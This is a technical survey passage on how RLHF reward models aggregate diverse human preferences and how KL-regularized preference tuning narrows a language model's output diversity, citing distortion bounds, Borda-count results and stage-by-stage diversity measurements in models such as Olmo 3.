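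Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner. Dong and colleagues give an example in which two thirds of people prefer the first answer to the second, two thirds prefer the second to the third, and two thirds prefer the third to the first. Matching each preference would require a reward gap of ln 2, about 0.69, but the gaps around any cycle of answers must add up to zero. The best fit gives all three answers the same reward and predicts an even split in every comparison, so the score favours none of them but loses the two-thirds majorities.

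### How closely real reward models follow the rule

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the theorem on artificial data in which each answer is a number between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, everyone's utility (how much they value the answer) equals the number. From 0.8 upwards, utility is twice the number for half of the people and zero for the rest. Average utility therefore rises steadily throughout, but at 0.8, where answers become divisive, the Borda score drops from about 0.9 to 0.45. The learned scores closely followed the Borda score, including the drop.

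They also trained language-model reward models on a public Anthropic dataset. Raters had judged half of the comparisons by which answer was more helpful and half by which was less harmful, but the reward model received no label showing which standard applied. The researchers then tested the models on pairs of answers to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. A model trained only on the helpfulness data scored the harmful answer higher in 52.4% of cases, and one trained only on the harmlessness data did so in 3.7%. The two standards conflict, and a model trained on both fell in between, at 25.1%. This confirms that real reward models average over hidden differences, though other ways of averaging would probably have given a similar result.

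Real models differ most from the ideal in how they assign rewards. A neural network computes every reward from shared parameters, so changing one reward changes others. Ge and colleagues proved that a reward model that is linear in fixed features of the text can rank the answer every rater prefers below the alternative. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, extended the result to polynomials of any fixed degree and to small neural networks of any fixed width. Where raters disagree, large reward gaps raise the training loss, which limits how strongly the model can separate answers overall. Within that limit, training favors the comparisons that are most common or involve the largest differences, so the model can get a rare, subtle comparison wrong even when everyone agrees on it.

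Giving a reward model more detailed features does not necessarily make it more accurate. Dong and colleagues split the model's error into two parts, one from treating different answers as identical and one from preferences that no single score can represent. More detail reduces the first part but can increase the second, because the model can then distinguish more answers whose rankings conflict. In experiments with ratings of jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total error was often smallest at an intermediate level of detail.

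Given these results, the Borda count describes the goal of training well, but it is a less reliable guide to how a particular reward model will rank a particular pair of answers.

### What comparisons hide

A comparison records which answer a person prefers, but not by how much. Suppose information about the Pell Grant is worth 1 to the 20% of customers who need it and 0 to the rest, while the other content is worth 0.1 to the rest and 0 to those who need the grant. The grant information has a higher average utility (0.20) than the other content (0.08), but the other content wins 80% of the comparisons if customers pick what they would rather read. It would win the same 80% if it were worth 1 to the majority.

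When people choose somewhat inconsistently, their choices can reveal how strongly they feel, but not reliably. Suppose two people choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, and one answer wins 60% of their pooled comparisons. Both might slightly prefer it, each with a reward gap of 0.4 between the answers. Or one might strongly prefer it, with a gap of 13.8, while the other prefers the alternative by 1.4, for an average gap of 6.2 in the first answer's favor. Procaccia and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the average reward from such data, even with two people and two answers, and that the error can be arbitrarily large.

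When each person makes only one comparison, it is also impossible to tell from the data whether people disagree or are each unsure, as in the Pell Grant example. An even split could mean that half the public strongly prefers each answer, or that people are indifferent and pick at random. In the first case a developer might want to offer both answers, while in the second either would do.

Asking everyone the same question twice would distinguish people with strong views, who would repeat their choice, from indifferent people, who would change it about half the time. Halpern and colleagues survey results showing that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out the full mix of preferences in a population. Asking people to choose the best of three answers can achieve the same, and the time they take to decide also helps show how strongly they feel. Much of this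 information already exists, since contractors typically judge many pairs each. Standard reward models do not use it because they are trained without information about which choices came from the same person.

### How much satisfaction averaging can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much this missing information can cost. They assume that each person gives every answer a utility u between 0 and 1 and prefers y to z with probability

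σ(η · (u(y) − u(z)))

where η measures how reliably people choose the answer they value more. A person who values y at 1 and z at 0 picks y 73% of the time if η is 1 and 99% of the time if η is 5. (Gölz and colleagues write β for this quantity, which is unrelated to the weight β on the KL penalty.)

The distortion of a training method is the highest average utility that any model could achieve, divided by the average utility that the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 means that nothing is lost, and a distortion of 2 means that people may get only half of what was possible. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

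(η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

when there are many possible answers. This is 1.08 for η = 1, 2.53 for η = 5 and 5.00 for η = 10.

The limit gets worse as people choose more consistently, which corresponds to a larger η. When η is small, the chance of choosing an answer rises almost linearly with the utility gap, so average choices track average utility. When η is large, even a mild preference leads to a nearly certain choice, so choices no longer carry information about how strong the preference is.

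The proof uses a small minority with intense preferences. With η = 5, suppose that 2% of people value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. The other 98% value the special answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.008. Every answer then has a 50% chance of winning against any other, so the data cannot show which one is special, even though its average utility is 2.5 times that of any other.

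RLHF can have higher distortion than this unavoidable minimum. Without a KL penalty, it chooses the Borda winner, and for large η its distortion lies between about η and η²/4. Nash learning from human feedback, which trains on pairwise preferences without reducing them to a score, achieves the minimum.

When training limits how far the model may move from the reference model, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with η. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three answers. Most people value c at 1, a slightly and b not at all, while a tiny minority values only b. Raters see c far more often than a or b, so the rewards of a and b depend almost entirely on how often each beats c. The minority's votes make b beat c slightly more often than a does, even though most people prefer a to b. The reference model almost never produces c, and the limit prevents training from making it common,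 so the model is left with a and b, and training favors b. With η = 10 and c about 22,000 times as common in the comparisons as either of the others, a minority of three people in ten thousand is enough to make the model deliver less than a three-hundredth of the average utility it could have achieved.

The same concern applies to rankings of models. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, asks users to choose between answers from two anonymous models and fits Bradley–Terry scores to their choices. Gölz and colleagues point out that the top model might be much less useful on average than one ranked below it. The leaderboard also shows new and highly ranked models more often, and such uneven sampling can make the possible loss in average usefulness unbounded.

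#### The reply

Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that the exponential loss comes from the mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the reference model gives. (Haghtalab is an author of both papers.) When RLHF uses reward clipping, which caps extreme rewards, its distortion grows roughly as η · B under typical conditions. B bounds the logarithm of the ratio between how often an answer appears in the comparisons and how often the reference model gives it. Because of the logarithm, a thousandfold mismatch gives a B of only about 7. Without any mismatch, RLHF's distortion is within a constant factor of the unavoidable minimum. They conclude in the lay summary that diverse preferences do not usually make RLHF break down.

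The reply is convincing about the exponential case, which needed an extreme mismatch. How closely real training matches the favourable case depends on where developers get the answers they compare. Answers sampled from the reference model satisfy the condition, but answers from other models, such as the Qwen answers the Olmo 3 team used, may not.

Losses can be modest when preferences are less extreme. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one training comparison per person. When Nash learning chose one mix of coffees for everybody, the group that fared worst had an average distortion of 1.28. A method that could serve each group differently reduced this to 1.08. The result suggests that worst-case bounds can greatly overstate typical losses, although choosing among four coffees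 is much simpler than choosing among the possible answers to a political question.

Neither paper defends RLHF as a way to preserve variety. Distortion compares a method's average utility with the highest possible average, which a model without a KL limit can always reach by giving everyone the same answer. Brodkey and colleagues give an example with two answers and two equally common types of user. Each type values a different answer at 1 and the other at 0. Any model that treats all users alike achieves an average utility of 0.5, whether it always gives one answer or mixes them, while a model that knew each user's type would achieve 1. RLHF could therefore have nearly the best possible distortion and still give half of its users an answer they don't value.

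### The case for a compromise

Choosing B over A in the original example is arguably fair, because everybody ranks B first or second, while 45% of people rank A last. If a first choice is worth 1 to each person, a second choice 0.5 and a last choice 0, the average utilities are 0.55 for A, 0.725 for B and 0.225 for C, the same as the Borda scores. B can still have a higher average than A if the majority values B well below 0.5. If x is B's value to the majority, B's average is 0.55x + 0.45, which exceeds A's 0.55 when x is above about 0.18.

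Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda ranking matches the ranking by average utility if individual deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. This condition fails when some answers are much more divisive than others, which is the case that matters most for answers preferred by a minority.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the Borda score replaces each person's utility for an answer with its percentile among that person's utilities for all the answers. Someone who ranks an answer last because it would devastate them therefore has no more influence than someone who ranks it last but barely minds it. This is why Borda scoring hurts the students who need the Pell Grant. It also stops a small group with extreme preferences from determining everyone's answers, and they warn that catering to such groups could be dangerous.

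When two answers have the same average utility, there are good reasons to prefer the more broadly acceptable one. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half of them and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but many people would consider the first fairer. The standard objection is that a rule favouring broad acceptability rewards bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

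How much this objection matters depends on what the voting rule is used for. A town that can build only one library needs a compromise, and Borda's method was designed for collective choices of that kind. A chatbot answers each person separately, so one user's answer need not be a compromise with another's. If the model cannot tell users apart, however, varying its answers lowers average utility. With the utilities above, the average would be about 0.64 if the model gave A and B equally often, compared with 0.725 if it always gave B. The compromise may well be the best single answer for an anonymous user. The case for it is weaker when users reveal what they want or ask for several ideas and can pick among them.

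### A ranking does not reduce variety

A ranking that favours bland answers does not by itself make a model's output less varied, because a reward model only assigns scores to answers. If people like ten novels equally well, all ten have the same Borda score, and a model can vary its recommendations among them without losing reward. In the example with A, B and C, a model could draw answers in proportion to their Borda scores. It would then give A, the majority's favourite, 37% of the time, B 48% and C 15%, with the ranking unchanged.

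Halpern and colleagues therefore attribute the narrowing to the optimization stage, where it can occur "even when the reward itself supports a broader range of responses". The standard objective is to maximize average reward minus the KL penalty, not to produce answers in proportion to their scores. Without the penalty, the best model gives only the highest-scoring answer, however small its lead, and a slight error in the rewards can change which answer that is.

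## How optimization turns a small lead into near-uniform answers

Without a KL penalty, training makes a model give only the most preferred answer, even if that answer's lead is tiny. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which 51% of people prefer one of two answers. Even if the reward model captures this split perfectly, the tuned model gives the 51% answer every time. A KL penalty leaves the other answer some probability, which can be calculated with a short formula.

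### The best model under the penalty

Take one prompt and give each answer y the probability

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π_ref · exp(r/β) over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Each answer starts with its probability under the reference model, which then grows or shrinks according to its reward.

To see that no other model does better, solve the equation for the reward. This gives r(y) = β · log [π*(y) / π_ref(y)] + β · log Z. Putting that into the training objective makes the reference model cancel out:

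average of r(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term on the right is the same for every model π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum. The title of one early paper, *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, suggests treating the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) conclude that training moves the model toward a target that the reward, the reference model and β have already fixed, so if that target has little variety, training longer or optimizing better won't add any.

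Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes Z:

π*(A) / π*(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] · exp((r(A) − r(B))/β)

The odds between two answers therefore depend only on their starting odds, their reward gap and β. The odds grow exponentially with the reward gap, so a modest lead in reward can make the model give one answer far more often than the other.

### From four to one to a million to one

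With only two answers, a well-fitted reward model has a gap of ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the population preference probability for A. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, combine this with the optimum. The exponential and the logarithm cancel, leaving

π*(A) / π*(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] · (p/(1−p))^(1/β)

If the reference model gives both answers equally often and β is 1, the tuned model gives each answer in proportion to the share of people who prefer it. At β = 0.1, training raises the odds to the tenth power. An 80/20 split has odds of 4 to 1, and 4¹⁰ is 1,048,576, so the minority's answer appears about once in a million responses. Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1.

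The table shows how often the optimal model gives A when the reference model gives both answers equally often.

| People who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52.0% | 59.9% | 98.2% |
| 55% | 55% | 59.9% | 88.1% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 60% | 69.2% | 98.3% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 94.1% | 99.9999% | over 99.99% |

How much tuning widens a near-even split depends on β. A 52/48 preference becomes 69/31 at β = 0.1, the top of the usual range, and 99.97/0.03 at β = 0.01, the bottom. Slocum and colleagues suggest that a tuned model would choose one of two synonyms nearly every time, even when people have no strong preference between them, but this is true only if β is small enough.

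The effect of β also depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. The table assumes rewards on the Bradley–Terry scale, so a developer who rescales them will get different shares from the same β. With majority-voted labels, the reward gap keeps growing even for a 51/49 split, until something else in training limits it.

Slocum and colleagues blame the loss of diversity on the KL penalty, which seems odd, because removing the penalty would make the loss worse. Their argument is that one weight controls two things. The penalty favours output that is spread over many answers, and it also favours answers that the reference model finds likely. A developer who lowers β to let the model move away from its starting point weakens both effects. (Their remedy is to give each effect its own weight.)

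### More than two answers

Slocum and colleagues extend the result to many answers by assuming that a single score per answer explains everyone's choices. The share of people who like an answer best then replaces p. They imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and job training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. If the reference model gave the four answers equally often, the optimized model would give the minimum wage answer 81% of the time at β = 0.5 and more than 99.99% of the time at β = 0.1.

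The earlier example with answers A, B and C breaks that assumption, because no set of rewards could match all three comparisons. The best-fitting rewards were 0 for A, 0.53 for B and −0.99 for C. With a reference model that gives each answer a third of the time, the optimum is

| Answer | People who rank it first | Output at β = 1 | Output at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 33% | 0.5% |
| B | 45% | 55% | 99.5% |
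| C | 0% | 12% | 1 in 4 million |

Answer A almost disappears, although most people rank it first and would choose it over B. Slocum and colleagues say that tuned models overweight majority opinions. This is accurate when there are two answers, but with three or more, optimization amplifies whichever answer has the highest Borda score.

### Ties and rare answers

Two answers with exactly the same reward keep the proportions they had in the reference model at any β, because the exponential factor is 1. Suppose the reference model recommends one novel 60% of the time and forty others 1% of the time each. If people like all 41 equally, the optimal model recommends each novel as often as the reference model does, so preference tuning neither narrows the recommendations nor corrects the reference model's habit of favoring one novel.

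The same rule applies to different wordings of one idea. Wordings that people like equally well keep their relative proportions while the idea becomes more or less common. A tuned model could therefore stop expressing a viewpoint and still vary the wording of its answers.

When an answer is both rare and slightly less popular, the two disadvantages multiply. If a reference model compares time to a river in 90% of its answers and to a weaver in 3%, the river starts with odds of 30 to 1. At β = 0.1, a 60/40 preference for the river multiplies those odds by 58, to about 1,700 to 1.

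A rare answer with a higher reward can overtake a common one. In an example from GX-Chen and colleagues, one answer has a reward of 0.75 and another a reward of 1, but the better answer starts out 6.7 times rarer. The two become equally likely when

β = (difference in reward) / (log of the ratio of their reference probabilities)

which is about 0.13 here. Above that value the common answer stays ahead, and below it the better one leads, by 22 to 1 at β = 0.05 and about ten billion to 1 at β = 0.01. Strong optimization can therefore bring out an answer that the reference model rarely gave, but the previous favourite then becomes rare.

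*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from the same formula that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse, the concentration of output on very few answers. It correctly proves that the optimum gives every answer some probability, provided the reference model does, but that probability can be vanishingly small. With an 80/20 split and β = 0.01, the minority's answer would appear once in about 10⁶⁰ attempts.

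### Why common settings produce a single peak

GX-Chen and colleagues call a target distribution multimodal if it gives every high-reward answer a high probability. They argue that common settings rule out such a target, even with perfect optimization and unlimited computing power.

One such setting is a small β with unequal rewards. If two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, a β of 0.001 makes the higher-reward answer e¹⁰⁰ times as likely as the other, a factor of more than 10⁴³. The target distribution then almost never produces the lower-reward answer, even if both are excellent.

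Equal rewards can also leave a single peak if the reference model strongly favours one answer. This is common in mathematics training, where every correct solution earns a reward of 1. If the reference model uses one correct method a thousand times less often than another, that method stays a thousand times rarer after training, and lowering β does not change that ratio. The peak comes from earlier training and the optimization only fails to remove it, so this case provides little evidence about whether human approval makes answers more alike.

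Some developers have tried reversing the penalty, so that it averages over the reference model's answers instead of the tuned model's. Many people expect this "forward" KL penalty to protect variety, because it becomes very large when the model abandons an answer that the reference model gives. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum then becomes

β · π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. They find that this target, too, tends to have one peak under common settings, and tied answers again keep their reference proportions. But the decline is much gentler. For an 80/20 split at β = 0.1, with equal starting probabilities, this formula leaves the minority's answer about 3.5% of the output instead of one part in a million. The direction of the penalty matters a good deal to a minority, even if both targets count as single-peaked.

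### If raters prefer familiar text

Exact ties may be less common than they seem. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters systematically favour familiar text, a tendency they call typicality bias. They draw on psychological research showing that people come to like things they have met before and tend to judge easily read statements as more truthful. They write the reward as

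r(y) = r_true(y) + α · log π_ref(y)

plus a term that depends only on the prompt and so has no effect. Here r_true is how useful the answer is, and α is the strength of the bias. The probability that a base model gives to a text serves as the measure of familiarity, since such a model has learned what text usually looks like. Putting this reward into the optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β)

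where ∝ means "proportional to". Equally useful answers no longer keep their proportions. If α is 0.2 and β is 0.1, the exponent is 3, and a 60/40 split in the reference model becomes 77/23. With a smaller β, the familiar answer takes nearly everything.

*Verbalized Sampling* tests for the bias using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, people tended to give the higher helpfulness rating to the answer to which a base model assigned the higher probability. The estimate of α was 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 using GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. Moving from one standard deviation below the average difference in familiarity to one above it raised an answer's chance of being rated more helpful by 17 to 19 percentage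 points.

They also compared five other base models with four preference datasets. The answer to which the base model assigned a higher probability was preferred in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. One of the datasets, UltraFeedback, contains judgements by GPT-4, so the pattern doesn't reflect human taste alone.

These tests give good evidence that preferred answers are more predictable on average, but they show less clearly why. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, and predictable text may be better written.

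The size of the effect on a tuned model is much less certain. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the exponent would be 6.7, enough to turn a 60/40 tie into 94/6. But that estimate of α is based on the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the sum over all tokens in the answer. For two answers of 200 tokens each, α becomes 0.57/200, or about 0.003. The exponent is then only 1.03 at β = 0.1 and 1.3 at β = 0.01, which barely sharpens a 60/40 tie. The HelpSteer result is evidence that the bias exists, but it does not establish that the bias is a major cause of uniform answers.

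Zhang and colleagues stress that even a perfect reward model would reproduce the bias in the data. Calling this a "bias" is debatable, because if people really do enjoy familiar text more, then favouring it is part of what average approval means.

### A score for one answer cannot reward variety

People can also value variety itself, but the standard reward can't account for this because it scores one answer to one prompt at a time. A model's average reward is the sum of π(y) · r(y) over all answers, where π(y) is the probability of answer y and r(y) is its reward, so no mixture of answers can average more than the reward of the best single answer.

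Suppose people like one joke about coffee slightly more than any other. Someone who asks for a joke on five days would rather hear five different jokes, but the model earns the full reward each time it repeats the favorite. Raters who compare two jokes side by side can't correct this, because they don't know what the model told anyone else. They could reward variety only within a single answer, such as a list of five jokes.

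In the standard objective, only the KL penalty discourages repetition, and at the usual settings it does so weakly. If the reference model gives an answer with probability q, a model that always gives that answer has a KL divergence of ln(1/q) from it. For one of ten equally likely answers this is 2.3, so at β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.23. Always giving the best answer therefore scores higher than keeping all ten equally likely if its reward exceeds their average by more than 0.23. On the Bradley–Terry scale, that gap corresponds to a preference of only 56/44. At β = 0.01, a preference of 50.6/49.4 is enough.

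This amplification is harmless or even desirable for many requests. A model that is 80% sure of a fact should say "probably" every time, rather than "yes" four times out of five. Amplification can also correct for careless rating. If everyone prefers A but one choice in five is a mistake, the data show an 80/20 split, and a model that always gives A serves everyone well. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in the public Anthropic data used in their study, and that researchers attribute much of this disagreement to noise. But optimization amplifies the majority's lead just as strongly when the split reflects lasting differences in taste.

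### How closely real training follows the formula

The formula gives the end point of perfect training, which real models rarely reach. Xiao and colleagues note that stopping early reduces the distortion but does not remove it, because the model is still moving toward the same target. In their own experiments with Llama-2-7B, reducing β from 1 to 0.1 lowered the entropy of the output, a measure of its unpredictability, only from 1.05 to 0.92. One would expect a larger change from a model close to the optimum, where the reduction raises every preference to the tenth power. (Entropy is an imperfect test, since it also counts differences in wording that people may like equally well.)

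DPO can depart from the formula in the other direction. When a dataset has only one judgement per pair, every pair looks unanimous, and the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers widens. The length of training and the model's shared parameters may then limit the gap more than β does.

#### How training can break a tie

Training can also remove variety that the optimal model would keep. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to output a random number, either 1 or 2, and rewarded both equally if the format was right and gave no reward for anything else. According to the formula, equal rewards should have preserved the original model's proportions of 1s and 2s. Instead, across several values of β, all but one of the standard runs ended up giving only one number. Most settled on 1, which the original model already favoured, but the starting proportions cannot explain the runs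 that settled on 2.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation. They consider a simplified model that adjusts the probability of each answer directly, and show that

rate of change of log [π(A)/π(B)] = π(A) · a(A) − π(B) · a(B)

where a is an answer's advantage, meaning its reward minus the model's current average reward. Training reinforces common answers more because the model produces them more often. Suppose a model outputs 1 in 30% of attempts, 2 in 20% and something invalid in the other 50%. Both numbers have an advantage of 0.5, so the two terms are 0.15 and 0.10, and 1 pulls ahead. By the time invalid outputs have fallen to 1%, the odds of 1 against 2 have risen from 1.5 to nearly 5.

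The equation doesn't fully support Sinha and colleagues' conclusion that collapse is inevitable, even among equally good answers. The advantages shrink as invalid outputs disappear, so the process slows. The equation also covers only reward, while a KL penalty pulls equally rewarded answers back toward their proportions in the reference model. But that pull is weak when β is small, and chance differences in which answers the model samples can add to the imbalance. In a test on a simple grid with four equally good regions, standard training concentrated on one of them, even with a bonus for spreading out.

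This problem is probably most serious in training on checkable answers, where exact ties are common and many developers drop the KL penalty. Without the penalty, every mixture of the top-scoring answers earns the same reward, so nothing restores an answer that training makes rare by chance.

#### Errors in the reward

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) observe that a reward learned from data always contains some error. Preference tuning therefore seldom gives two equally popular answers exactly the same reward, and optimization amplifies the error as readily as it amplifies real preferences. An error that favors one of the answers by 0.1 multiplies its odds over the other by 2.7 at β = 0.1 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.01. Kwa and colleagues also show that the KL penalty does not solve the problem when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors occur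 more often than in a bell curve.

The Artificial Hivemind study found that reward models often give different scores to answers that people like about equally. Training on these scoring errors could make a model repetitive, but if two companies' reward models make unrelated errors, their assistants should repeat different answers. The errors would make assistants more alike only if the companies' reward models shared them, perhaps because they were trained on similar data.

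#### A test with a learned reward

GX-Chen and colleagues found much less narrowing in a more realistic experiment than in the random-number task. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on real user prompts with a learned reward model, using two standard algorithms. The average number of functionally distinct answers per prompt fell from 4.01 to 3.96 with one algorithm and 3.88 with the other, well within the standard errors of about 0.25. A measure of variety in meaning fell by about an eighth, from 0.220 to 0.193 and 0.192, while variety in word sequences increased. The starting model may already have lost variety in earlier training, which would leave less to lose. Still, the average reward rose from 10.9 to 14.8 and 15.6, so a model can gain substantial reward without converging on one answer.

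## Which stage of training narrows the answers

If human approval makes a model repetitive, most of the loss of variety should come during preference tuning. Researchers can test this by asking a model the same questions before and after each stage of its training. In the most detailed study of this kind, the largest loss came earlier, during SFT, when the model learned to imitate example answers. But many such examples come from models already trained on human approval, so the timing of the loss does not show what caused it. Nearly all the results below concern variety within one model.

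### The early dispute over mode collapse

In 2022 a researcher writing as janus noticed that text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, gave almost the same reply every time to odd questions such as "are bugs real?" The reply was that there is no one answer, and many of the tokens in it had a probability above 99%. When janus asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, the model strongly favoured 97, while an older base model spread its choices fairly evenly. Raising the sampling temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely, but the replies barely changed at 1.4 and soon turned into nonsense at 1.9.

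The 2022 post *Mysteries of mode collapse* originally had "due to RLHF" in its title. Several sources then told janus that OpenAI had not used RLHF on this model, and janus added a correction.

A reply, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023), explains that OpenAI had fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on highly rated samples. It reports the same tests on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, and that model did not show the preference for 97. Across several prompts, the base model was not consistently the least predictable.

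One commenter objected that the measurements covered only the unpredictability of the next token. OpenAI had once over-optimized a model for positive sentiment, and all its stories ended in a wedding party. The wording of such a model's stories could still vary on the way to that ending, making the model look varied token by token. The commenter also found the RLHF model's poems much more alike than those of text-davinci-002.

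The correction showed that a model can become repetitive without reinforcement learning. It didn't rule out human approval as a cause, because text-davinci-002 was trained to imitate samples that people had rated highly.

### A direct comparison on summaries

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with RLHF in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They fine-tuned a 7B LLaMA model on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries, then applied RLHF using a reward model fitted to about 64,000 comparisons by hired raters. Each version wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. The RLHF summaries of a post were much more alike than the SFT summaries, in both word sequences and embeddings. The two versions showed no meaningful difference in how much their summaries contradicted each other, though summaries of a single post leave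 little room for contradiction.

Kirk and colleagues also tested whether the reward model narrows the output when it is used only to select answers. The SFT model generated 16 summaries of each post, and the reward model picked the best. They then measured how similar the summaries of different posts were. On the word and embedding measures, the selected summaries were at least as varied as ordinary SFT summaries, while the RLHF summaries were slightly less varied. This suggests that the loss of variety came from training the model to maximize the reward model's score, as the theory in the previous section predicts.

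Another result from Kirk and colleagues contradicts that theory. When they raised the KL penalty, which should keep the tuned model closer to the more varied SFT model, the answers to each post became even less varied. They do not explain why.

On general instructions, they found no meaningful difference in variety between SFT and RLHF. They suspect that their measures work badly on long answers. Another possible reason is that the SFT model had learned to imitate a model trained with RLHF, and may have picked up its lack of variety. The models in this test came from a project called AlpacaFarm, whose SFT examples came from text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF.

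### Losses by stage in Olmo 3

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras traced the loss in more detail in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* They tested 13 checkpoints of the 7B Olmo 3 model on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and contested topics. Each checkpoint answered every prompt 16 times. They mainly measured the average embedding distance between answers (one minus cosine similarity), using only the final answer for reasoning models.

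The table gives the change at each stage in percentage points, where the base model's variety is 100%.

| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasoning) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (chat) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (no SFT or DPO) | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The −38 for Instruct is relative to the base model, but its SFT started from the Think model after SFT, which had only 38% of the base model's variety left. Training on 2.2 million more examples, from sources that included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, raised this to 62%, so imitation can restore variety as well as remove it. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the breadth of the examples, since Think had learned from only two models.

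How much a stage removes also depends on how much is left, so a stage can look harmless just because an earlier stage did the same damage first. DPO removed 23 of Instruct's remaining 62 points (37%), close to the proportion Instruct had lost by the end of SFT, but only about a tenth of what Think had left.

The RL-Zero models kept nearly all their variety, losing 12% when rewarded for working code and 1% when rewarded for following instructions. Automatic rewards therefore seem to be a minor cause overall, though on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the Instruct model's loss during reinforcement learning equaled 37% of the base model's variety. The RL-Zero models also changed less in other ways. Their stories were no better than the base model's, and they solved 50–61% of the GSM8K problems on the first try, compared with 93% for Think.

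This study offers little evidence about human approval itself, because no people judged Olmo's preference pairs. The DPO figures show the effect of preference tuning as a method, regardless of who or what chooses the preferred answers.

#### Stories and contested topics

On story prompts, the tuned models told more similar stories than the base model did, though in more varied wording. Think's score for varied word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the embedding distance between its stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The effective number of different stories among 16, measured by the Vendi score, fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. A judge model still preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

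Think lost the most variety on two datasets that Karouzos and colleagues classify as value-laden. It lost 78% on PRISM, which covers contested topics, and 79% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They argue that two teacher models cannot provide the range of perspectives these questions need.

TruthfulQA is a poor example of this because its questions have right answers, and a model that stops repeating myths should become more uniform. PRISM is a better test, but the contradiction measure gives a different result there. Think's answers still contradicted one another more often than they followed from one another, while the reverse was true for Instruct. Karouzos and colleagues can't tell whether Think's contradictions reflect different views or incoherence. A 78% fall in embedding distance therefore doesn't mean that 78% of the views disappeared.

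### Wrong answers and good answers

A base model's answers may vary partly because it makes many different mistakes, and training that removes the mistakes also removes the variety they add. The Olmo base model, for example, was right in 56% of its attempts on GSM8K. To separate this effect from any loss of variety among correct answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety again on six tasks with checkable answers, using only the correct answers.

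After this correction, 83% of the loss remained on a test of following format instructions, 57–64% in mathematics, and 38% and under 10% on two tests of code. On the second code test, better accuracy explains almost all of the fall in embedding distance. The same correction is impossible for disputes about values, because no answer key shows which of the lost answers were mistakes.

Narrowing, even among correct answers, reduces how much accuracy can be gained by sampling several answers and taking the most common one. Doing this with 16 answers added 24 points to the base model's score on GSM8K but only 0.4 to Think's. Think's score was already high, and the model gave nearly the same answer each time.

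#### Can preference tuning increase useful variety?

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* that variety matters only among answers good enough to use. They gave models from the Llama and Tülu families 108 open-ended programming tasks and collected 32 programs for each. A program counted as valid if it ran without errors on a set of test inputs, and two programs counted as the same if they gave identical outputs on those inputs. Their measure, "effective semantic diversity", is the number of different valid programs divided by the number of attempts.

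Suppose a base model and a tuned model each write 32 programs. Eight of the base model's programs run, and all eight do different things. The tuned model has 28 that run, but they do only 14 different things. The effective diversity is 25% for the base model and 44% for the tuned one, even though half of the tuned model's working programs are duplicates.

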